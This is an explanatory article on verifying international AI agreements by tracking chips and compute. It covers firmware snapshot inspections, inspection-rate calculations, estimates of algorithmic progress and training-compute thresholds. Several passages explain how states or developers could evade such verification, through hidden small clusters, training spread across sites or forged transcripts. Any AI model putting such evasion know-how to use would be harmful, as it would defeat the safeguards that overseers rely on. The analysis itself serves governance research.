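# The limits of compute-only verification for AI

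## What a compute-only regime checks and why it starts with chips

Compute-only verification is a way of checking that states or companies keep to agreed limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Inspectors judge compliance solely by tracking compute, which means the specialised chips that AI runs on and the amount of computation those chips perform. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would work this way, often modelled on the inspection of nuclear material, but no such agreement is in force.

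Suppose an agreement forbids developers to use more than a fixed amount of computation to train one model. A company trains a model just under the limit, and inspectors confirm the count. Two years later the company trains another model with the same amount of computation, and inspectors confirm the count again. Yet the second model is far more capable than the first, because researchers have since found better training methods and assembled better data.

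Something close to this has happened. Chinchilla, a language model that Google's laboratory DeepMind published in 2022, did better on a wide range of language tests than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A good part of the gain came from DeepMind's decision to train a smaller network on much more text. The match is not exact, because Chinchilla also used 1.8 times the compute. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) puts its training at 5.76 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and GPT-3's at 3.14 × 10²³. But Shavit suggests that exceeding a limit by less than a factor of two may have little effect, since extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns.

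### The three inputs

Compute is one of three inputs to an AI system, along with algorithms and data. Ben Buchanan called them the "AI triad" in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He wrote, "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Algorithms include the design of the network and the procedure for training it. For GPT-3, OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text (the data). They designed a network with 175 billion adjustable numbers that learned to predict the next word (the algorithm), and they ran it for days on high-performance computers (the compute). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) counts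 researchers' skill as a further input, since people have to produce the other three.

The inputs can partly replace one another. A developer with a better method or a cleaner dataset needs less computation to reach the same capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and it reduces the compute needed for any given capability each year.

### Units of compute

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip often used as a yardstick, performs at most about 990 trillion FLOP per second at the numerical precision usual for training. Real workloads never reach that peak, and Sastry and colleagues assume they reach 30 percent of it. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP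 would take one H100 about 390,000 days, or 3,900 H100s about 100 days.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The unit also gives a rough idea of how much power a facility needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power demand of a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts.

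Developers use the same chips for training and inference. In training, a model learns from data, first in pretraining on large bodies of text and then in post-training, the later stages, such as reinforcement learning, that shape what it can do. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but popular services produce so many answers that inference already took up most AI compute in 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues. The largest training runs occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, while a few dozen chips may be enough to run one copy of the resulting model. Most proposals therefore concentrate on training, which gives a verifier more to observe.

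### Why compute is the easiest input to govern

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for starting with compute: outsiders can detect it, its owners can withhold it, anyone can count it, and very few firms make it.

Large AI data centres can be detected because of their size and power use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling are added, and the largest data centres cover several football fields, though an operator may still hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Access to chips can be withheld because they are physical objects. A user must possess or rent a chip, and whoever holds it can cut the user off. While one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Chips are also simple to quantify, since they come in whole numbers and have known speeds, memory sizes and connection rates.

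The supply chain for advanced chips depends on so few companies that inspecting a handful of sites would cover nearly all new production. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

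Algorithms are harder to track and control than chips. An algorithm takes up no visible space and costs almost nothing to copy, and once somebody has published it, no government can withdraw it. The United States tried to restrict RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed. Secrecy helps somewhat, and leading companies publish less about their methods than they did in 2019, but hackers can steal what a company does not publish.

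Data is slightly easier to govern. One can measure it in words or gigabytes, and the owner of a private dataset can refuse access to it. But GPT-3's filtered text would fit on a laptop drive, and no small group of suppliers controls the world's text. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs as follows.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium |
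| Can its holder exclude others? | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Can one measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Do few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also choose compute, after comparing inputs by how specific they are to AI development and how much physical space they take up. They want to limit intrusion, and inspectors who watch a bulky, specialised resource can leave most other activity alone. Electricity is bulky, but everybody uses it. Algorithms for large-scale AI are fairly specialised, but take up hardly any room. Compute is the only input they compare that does reasonably well on both criteria. Their comparison covers what an outsider can watch, not how much each input contributes to what a model can do.

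### The steps of a compute-only regime

On joining, each party first declares which AI chips it has, where they are and who owns them. Baker and colleagues also propose that large users declare what they run, including training data, code and model weights (the numbers a model has learned). Inspectors would test this material using technology that keeps it confidential. Lists of sites are less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

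Verifiers then record each new chip at the factory and trace it through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. By default, the parties do not allow transfers anywhere else. If verifiers cannot track a factory's output, the factory must stop production.

Some owners will not have declared all their chips, so verifiers also search for hidden ones, using satellite images, electricity and sales records, whistleblowers and espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of facilities, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the chips. If the tracking of new chips works, verifiers need to succeed in this search only once, when the agreement starts. But small clusters are much harder to find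 than large ones, and this becomes a bigger problem as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks.

Inspectors still have to check what the known chips run. A data centre that trains a permitted model looks the same from outside as one that trains a forbidden model, so inspectors need a record from inside the machines. Shavit's paper was the first full design for obtaining one.

### Shavit's design

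In this scheme, each chip has built-in control software, called firmware, that interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that in practice only those exact weights could produce, and stores it where the chip's owner cannot alter it. For every training run, the developer must store a transcript containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

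Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read out the fingerprints. The developer must then produce a transcript that accounts for each fingerprint, and the two sides test, without exposing the developer's secrets, whether training as the transcript describes would have produced the fingerprinted weights. An authentic transcript lets the inspectors work out how much compute the run used. Shavit finds it plausible that such tests would expose a forged transcript, but leaves the proof as an open problem.

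The number of chips to inspect follows from a short calculation. Let a forbidden run take H FLOP over T days, on chips that each perform *a* FLOP per day. It needs at least H/(aT) chips. If the owner has C chips in all, a randomly chosen one took part with probability H/(aTC). A chip that saves f snapshots a day on average has saved at least one during the run with probability 1 − e^(−fT). Multiplying the two gives q, the chance that a single inspection turns up evidence:

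q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT))

To catch the run with probability p, inspectors who make one round every T days must examine, in each round,

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

chips. Take a run the size of GPT-3's, done in 30 days by an owner of 100,000 H100s working at full speed. It occupies about 121 chips. With one snapshot every ten days, q comes to a little over one in a thousand, and a 90 percent chance of detection requires some 2,000 inspections a month, or 24,300 a year. For a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 400 times larger, Shavit's figure is 60 a year.

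Shavit estimates that monitoring the whole world for training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021, so this staffing looks feasible as long as the runs that matter are large. But the number of inspections rises roughly in proportion as the smallest run that inspectors must catch gets smaller, which happens whenever a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Shavit acknowledges this, and expects the most worrying runs to stay near the frontier of scale. Coverage would also have gaps. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and some chips would need an exemption because nobody can yet reliably tell AI training from, say, climate modelling.

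### More recent designs

Baker and colleagues try not to depend on any one device. They consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they divide the verifier's job into four checks: that the declared uses actually happened, that those uses obey the rules, that declared data centres do no undeclared work, and that every large cluster has been declared. A cheater needs only one gap, so the chance of catching a violation is about as good as the weakest check.

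For this reason, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. States could set these up fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical sources until research on them has made substantial progress.

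*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centres at little cost and that algorithms may improve quickly. In its scheme, every computation produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes which data and code the operator used without revealing them. The commitment comes either from the chip itself, through "confidential computing" features that some leading chips already have, or from specially inspected network equipment. The operator later submits the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Programs there test the data against the rules, and the parties see only the results.

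Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature, which gives some reason for caution. Meters built into chips, for example, would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Harack and colleagues avoid part of this delay by relying on equipment outside the chip. They think engineers might deploy it after as little as several months of focused work, but concede that the cost and difficulty at full scale are unknown. Existing law provides far less verification than either scheme would. The European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers above a compute threshold, relies on figures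 that developers report themselves.

### Verifying an input when the concern is capability

If these designs work, they establish which chips exist and what those chips computed, but the parties to an agreement want to know whether anyone has built a model with dangerous abilities. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists three things it helps verifiers to know: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do. A compute-only regime covers the first two. The mechanisms that Shavit and Baker and colleagues describe could also support tests of a model's abilities, but a regime that relied on such tests would no longer be compute-only.

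Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if inspectors prove that a developer stayed below a given number of operations, it takes a separate analysis to determine whether the rule addresses the danger that prompted it. Sastry and colleagues likewise call training compute only a high-level proxy for capability. They give the example of AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts protein structures at a superhuman level but took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a third of GPT-3's total. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that if the parties to a treaty control compute alone, progress continues through data and algorithms.

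How much this matters depends on what the parties fear. If they worry about whichever developer is furthest ahead, compute remains a fair guide, because the most capable models will probably still need the most compute as long as larger training runs keep producing more capable models. But if they worry about a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, a compute limit that puts it out of reach at signing will allow it some years later. Inspectors could then correctly report full compliance while a developer trained a model the agreement was meant to prevent.

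## Estimating how fast better algorithms replace compute

The faster the compute needed for an ability falls, the less time a compute limit keeps that ability out of reach. Published estimates say the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 to about 60 each year. The estimates differ partly because some cover only pretraining while others cover finished models. They also differ in whether they track the most capable models or the models that reach a given score with the least compute.

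### Effective compute

Analysts compare better methods with more computation by means of a quantity they call effective compute. Let C be the physical compute of a training run, in FLOP, and let A be the efficiency of its methods relative to a base year, in which A equals 1. Effective compute is then

E = A × C

If a developer's methods are six times as efficient as those of the base year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has the same effective compute as a run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the base-year methods. The two models should be about equally capable.

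If efficiency grows by a factor g every year, A equals g^t after t years. The same capability requires the same E, so a capability that takes C₀ today will take

C = C₀ / g^t

The table applies this to a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column gives the time until the same capability needs only as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Yearly gain g | Compute halves every | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Down to GPT-3's compute |
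|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.2 years |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² | 2.1 years |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 years |

An error in g compounds. A designer who assumes 3 when the true value is 6 is wrong by a factor of two after one year and eight after three. The time for the compute needed to fall from C₀ to C is less sensitive to g because it depends on the logarithm, as ln(C₀/C) / ln g. The value of g differs twentyfold between the top and bottom rows, but the time in the last column differs less than fourfold.

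For simplicity, the formula assumes that g is constant from year to year and that a method helps equally in small and large runs. There is now good evidence against the second assumption, and this problem matters most for the smallest numbers in the table.

### The historical estimate

Early measurements came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match the network AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites this result in its survey of earlier work.

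The usual reference for language models is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that efficiency doubled every eight months, which makes g about 2.8, usually rounded to 3. Over roughly a decade the gains multiply to about 22,000, so a developer in 2023 could match an old model with a tiny fraction of the compute that 2012 methods would have needed.

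Over those years developers improved their methods and enlarged their training runs at the same time, so a statistical analysis can easily attribute gains from one to the other. Whitfill (2025), as reported by Gundlach and colleagues, thinks correcting for this might cut the estimated total by about a factor of ten.

The estimate also stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining. Since then, developers have made large gains from post-training, above all with reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost much more to run. A measure of pretraining alone would miss such gains. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude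 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text), yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability. The figure of 3 is therefore best treated as historical, and it probably understates the present rate for finished models.

### An estimate from joined benchmarks

To include post-training, researchers have to compare what finished models can do. They normally use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. But new models soon answer nearly all of a benchmark's questions correctly, so no single benchmark covers a long period.

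Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets how steeply the score on a particular benchmark rises. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared as long as scores from enough other models link those benchmarks. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

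The next step was to separate the contribution of compute from that of better methods. Capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so Ho and colleagues wrote

capability = k × ln C + b

where k is what extra compute contributes and b stands for the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of openly released models. Within one generation, the models share their data and methods and differ in size, so the slope of capability against compute gives k. It averaged 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for every other model, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can give up some compute in exchange for that rise and end up with the same capability. The compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

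This figure is very uncertain, mostly because k is uncertain. The estimated yearly gain is 5× and 4× using the first two Llama generations, but 20× using Llama 3.1. Extra compute seems to have added less capability in Llama 3.1, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues distrust that result but had no strong reason to drop it. With the statistical error in each generation included, the estimates range from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

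They also repeated the calculation using the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones. The most capable model is sometimes built with mediocre methods and a great deal of compute. For the models with the best methods, the yearly gain was about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

The data limit what these estimates can show. A single number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involved images. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Ho and colleagues removed models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, because the compute used for the stronger model would otherwise go uncounted. Removing them makes sense when measuring improvements in methods, but a developer who wants to copy an existing capability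 with little compute may well use distillation.

### Estimates of catch-up

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, directly measured how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once somebody has first reached it.

Scher measured capability with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which averages ten common benchmarks, and took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. For a given score on the index, he picked out each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. He then plotted the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates and drew a line through the points. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. He repeated this for a series of scores, using models from 2023 to 2025.

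At most scores the yearly fall was by a factor of between about 5 and 70, but at one it was only 2 and at another about 30,000. Several lines rest on a handful of models released within a few months of one another. The median fall was by a factor of 16 a year. Scher also calculated an average that gave more weight to the scores he thought better supported, which was nearly 60.

A reader objected that the result was due to two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which were widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods. If a line starts with such a model, the next efficient model looks like a huge advance, though its developer may only have avoided waste. Scher reran the analysis without both models. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16. The reader then withdrew the objection about the two models, but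 maintained that a method whose answers vary this much cannot be very reliable. Even so, for one score on the index, the reader forecast a fall of about 13 times over the following year.

Other biases probably push the estimate up. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models also get part of their score from thinking longer when they answer, which uses more inference compute but does not count as training compute. However, Scher had to leave out many proprietary models because their compute was unknown outside the company, and this could make the estimate too low if some of them were more efficient than the models he included. He expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true value lay between 2 and 200. The median of 16 seems a better guide than the 60 in his title, because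 a few extreme slopes affect it less.

### The rate a verifier needs

Estimates of catch-up progress describe how fast the compute needed to reach a known capability falls. Estimates of frontier progress describe how much algorithmic advances improve the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up is likely to be faster because a follower, unlike the leader, knows that the goal is achievable, can often read how it was done, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs.

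The frontier rate is also harder to observe. Comparing the efficiency of 2025 methods with that of 2020 methods would require knowing what a developer in 2020 could have built with 2025 levels of compute. Nobody ran that experiment, so researchers have to extend the trend from smaller runs. They can measure the catch-up rate without extrapolating, because both the original model and the later one that matches it with less compute exist.

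If the parties to an agreement worry about an ability that some model already has, the verifier needs to know the catch-up rate, which determines when a small company, or a government with a hidden cluster, could build a model with the same ability. Most of the evidence for finished models puts this rate around 10 to 20 a year, and a designer would do well to check whether the regime would still work at a rate of 60.

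For abilities that no model has yet, the frontier rate is the better guide. If an agreement capped every training run at 10²⁶ FLOP and all the large developers obeyed, there would be no stronger model to copy from, and any advance would have to come from new methods at the permitted scale. Estimates of a factor of 3 to 6 a year are closer to this situation, though they come from a period when developers were free to build ever larger models.

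A regime would normally have to account for both rates at once. It might use the frontier rate to judge how far licensed developers will get under the cap, and the catch-up rate to judge how soon everyone else could reproduce their results.

### Finding the sources of the gains

All these estimates infer how much methods have improved from how well models perform. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which methods produced the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

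They began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and removed modern components one at a time. These included the function each artificial neuron applies to its input, the way the network represents word order, and the procedure for adjusting its weights during training. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

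Multiplying the separate savings, including the earlier switch to the Transformer, gives a factor of 21.7. But when Gundlach and colleagues tested all the changes together, the saving was only a factor of 7.9, because some of the improvements partly overlap. Any forecast that lists promising ideas and multiplies their benefits could overestimate the total saving in the same way.

Some innovations were too hard to test this way, so they took values from other research: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text), up to 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into units. Even with these added to what they could find in small models, the total gain is about 76 times. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred a gain nearly 300 times larger than that from the historical record.

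### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they varied model size. They trained Transformers alongside LSTMs, the type of network researchers used for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. To reach a fairly poor level of prediction, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a better level, which takes larger runs, it needed 29 times less.

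This happens when two methods improve with compute at different speeds. Suppose the prediction error of the old method falls in proportion to C^(−p), and that of the new method in proportion to C^(−q), with q larger than p. To match an old run of size C, the new method needs compute proportional to C^(p/q). The saving is therefore proportional to

C^(1 − p/q)

and it grows with every increase in C. If p and q are equal, the exponent is zero and the new method saves the same factor at every size. Most of the smaller changes behaved like that.

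Researchers call a method a scale-dependent innovation if its benefit grows with the size of the training run. Another example is the change in training practice that produced Chinchilla. Developers following an influential 2020 recipe put too much additional compute into larger networks and too little into more text. This hardly mattered for small runs, but the waste grew as runs became larger.

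Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to Transformers improves compute efficiency by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and all other changes by 2.6. Together these give a gain of about 3,360, which is smaller than the historical estimate by a factor of only 6.5. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the combined gain when measured in logarithms. In runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than chips improved over a similar period.

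The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. A small error in the measured exponents would change the factor of 352 considerably. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25 percent either way, and these two changes still accounted for most of the reconstructed gain. The precise multiples are much less certain, and the experiments leave out post-training and everything after 2023.

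The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline. If developers kept building mixture-of-experts Transformers by the same method but at ever larger scale, the models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63 percent a year from scale alone. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers would stay at a factor of two, a growth rate of zero. An analyst who used the LSTM as a baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented anything.

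E = A × C does not divide progress cleanly between methods and compute, since A itself changes with C. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026, it trains a better model with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching that model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods appear to have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. At 10²⁵ FLOP, however, the new methods would only have matched a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

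In this example, effective compute rises tenfold. Extra compute alone would have raised it by a factor of 3, and new methods alone by a factor of 2.5, which multiply to 7.5. The remaining factor of 1.33 appears only when the company has both, and there is no right way to assign it to either one.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small in AI companies' internal figures, because the companies probably compare new methods with ones only a few months old, and training runs do not grow much in that time. The distortion is far larger when the baseline is a network from 2012. The most useful figure for a verifier would be the second one in the example, the saving at a fixed run size, because that is the saving a developer under a cap can obtain. Companies could measure it quite easily, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

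Scale dependence also changes how to read the table at the start of this section. A method that saves a factor of 16 at 10²⁶ FLOP may save much less at 10²². As the compute needed for a given capability falls, some of the methods that reduced it lose part of their advantage, so progress towards very small runs should slow, though it is unknown by how much. Ho and colleagues considered this possibility but did not have enough data to test it.

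### Is compute still the main driver?

Many people describe compute as the main cause of AI progress, and the case for watching chips is stronger if they are right. One can test the claim by comparing the two factors in effective compute. Since capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the fair comparison uses logarithms. If training compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor g, the share of algorithms is

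ln g / (ln g + ln c)

Algorithms contribute more than half whenever g is larger than c.

Over the decade up to 2023, the compute used in training runs grew about ten-million-fold while estimated algorithmic efficiency grew 22,000-fold, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Algorithms therefore account for 38 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Their share in recent years depends on which estimates one uses. The training compute of notable models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year according to Sevilla and Roldán (2024), and that growth may have slowed since. The table shows the share of algorithms at that pace and at two slower ones.

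| Yearly growth in training compute | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times | 44% | 56% | 61% |
| 3 times | 50% | 62% | 67% |
| 2 times | 61% | 72% | 76% |

The result is similar on the benchmark scale. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would have delivered about 0.3 units with no increase in compute. That is 54 percent of the improvement, but their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units corresponds to 18 to 91 percent. Neither better methods nor more compute clearly dominates on these figures, and because the two interact, their contributions can't be separated precisely anyway.

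More recent evidence suggests that algorithms contribute more than compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, has access to figures that outside researchers have to guess. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If a company can advance the frontier without making its training runs much larger, c is close to 1 for that company and nearly all the gain comes from better methods and data.

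The forum user backslashN (2026) passed on a clarification, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the figure covers post-training as well as pretraining. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. That would fit a pattern in which a developer first reaches a new capability with a very large run and then reproduces most of it in a smaller model. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that the methods of 2026 are about three times as efficient. If so, a model of the same quality would now take about 10²⁶ FLOP.

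Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute behind these models have usually been too high. If analysts overestimate the compute of the newest models but not of older ones, they will attribute some of the progress from better methods to compute, and their value of g will be too low. In a one-year comparison, overestimating the newer year's compute by a factor of three would lower g by the same factor. Outside estimates of algorithmic progress that rely on such figures may therefore be conservative.

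Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which reflects researchers' need for chips to run experiments as well as final training runs. But most proposed thresholds limit the number of operations in the final run, and that number now explains less of the difference between one year's models and the next.

The pace may also be rising. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 units a year against 0.35. But their test also reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time in simulated data that had none. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also found signs of acceleration. It concluded in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as reported in *AI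 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI systems that now do part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates their share at less than half after accounting for the extra chips Anthropic probably gave its researchers.

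Whatever the cause, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress squares the yearly reduction in compute requirements, because capability follows the logarithm of effective compute. A requirement that used to fall by a factor of 6 a year would then fall by a factor of 36. The compute needed to match a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would drop below GPT-3's in about 19 months instead of a little over three years.

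## Choosing what to count and where to set the threshold

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a developer must report a training run, accept monitoring of it or not carry it out. Before choosing the number, drafters have to decide which operations count towards it. Two laws with the same limit of 10²⁵ FLOP will cover different models if one counts only pretraining and the other also counts later stages.

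### Training after pretraining

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pretraining compute, mostly for practical reasons. Published scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, describe pretraining. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished network a little further for some purpose, usually added about 1 percent to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was 14 percent. Many companies also fine-tune the same pretrained model, often repeatedly, and remeasuring every version would burden them all.

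These reasons have weakened since developers began to rely on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that this training raised the R1-Zero model's success rate from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Pretraining compute is the same for both versions, so counting it would miss the improvement. Anthropic's Sonnet models became more capable at nearly constant pretraining loss, which suggests that the pattern continued in 2026.

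A regime can count later stages as well as pretraining. A recital of the EU AI Act (a note on how to read the law) adds together pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that a model has produced. To check such a total, inspectors need records of every stage. Reinforcement learning complicates this because much of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. On a chip this looks like ordinary inference, so inspectors have to establish which outputs the developer used for training. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), reinforcement learning also needs fewer updates between devices, which makes it easier to divide among several sites. Somebody also has to keep the running total when a model changes hands, because companies often publish a model between stages and others continue to train it (Hooker,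 2024, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*).

Even a total that included all compute used after pretraining would understate how much that later work improves a model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and 1 percent more on fine-tuning. The total is 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still under a limit of 10²⁵. Yet the model could be as capable as one that had 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining alone.

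Heim and Koessler would keep the count simple and set the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten, to allow for better post-training. They doubted that post-training could make a model more capable than rivals with far more pretraining. That doubt was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to rely on now that some models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP have advanced the frontier.

### Longer reasoning at inference

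A finished model can also do better if its user lets it work longer or try several times. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose from 71.0 to 86.7 percent. This gain came after training, so it would not show up in any count of training compute.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two. A tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining, so multiplying inference by m has the same effect as multiplying pretraining by m^0.7. To make a model trained with C FLOP perform like one trained with L, a user therefore needs to multiply inference by

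m = (L / C)^(1/0.7)

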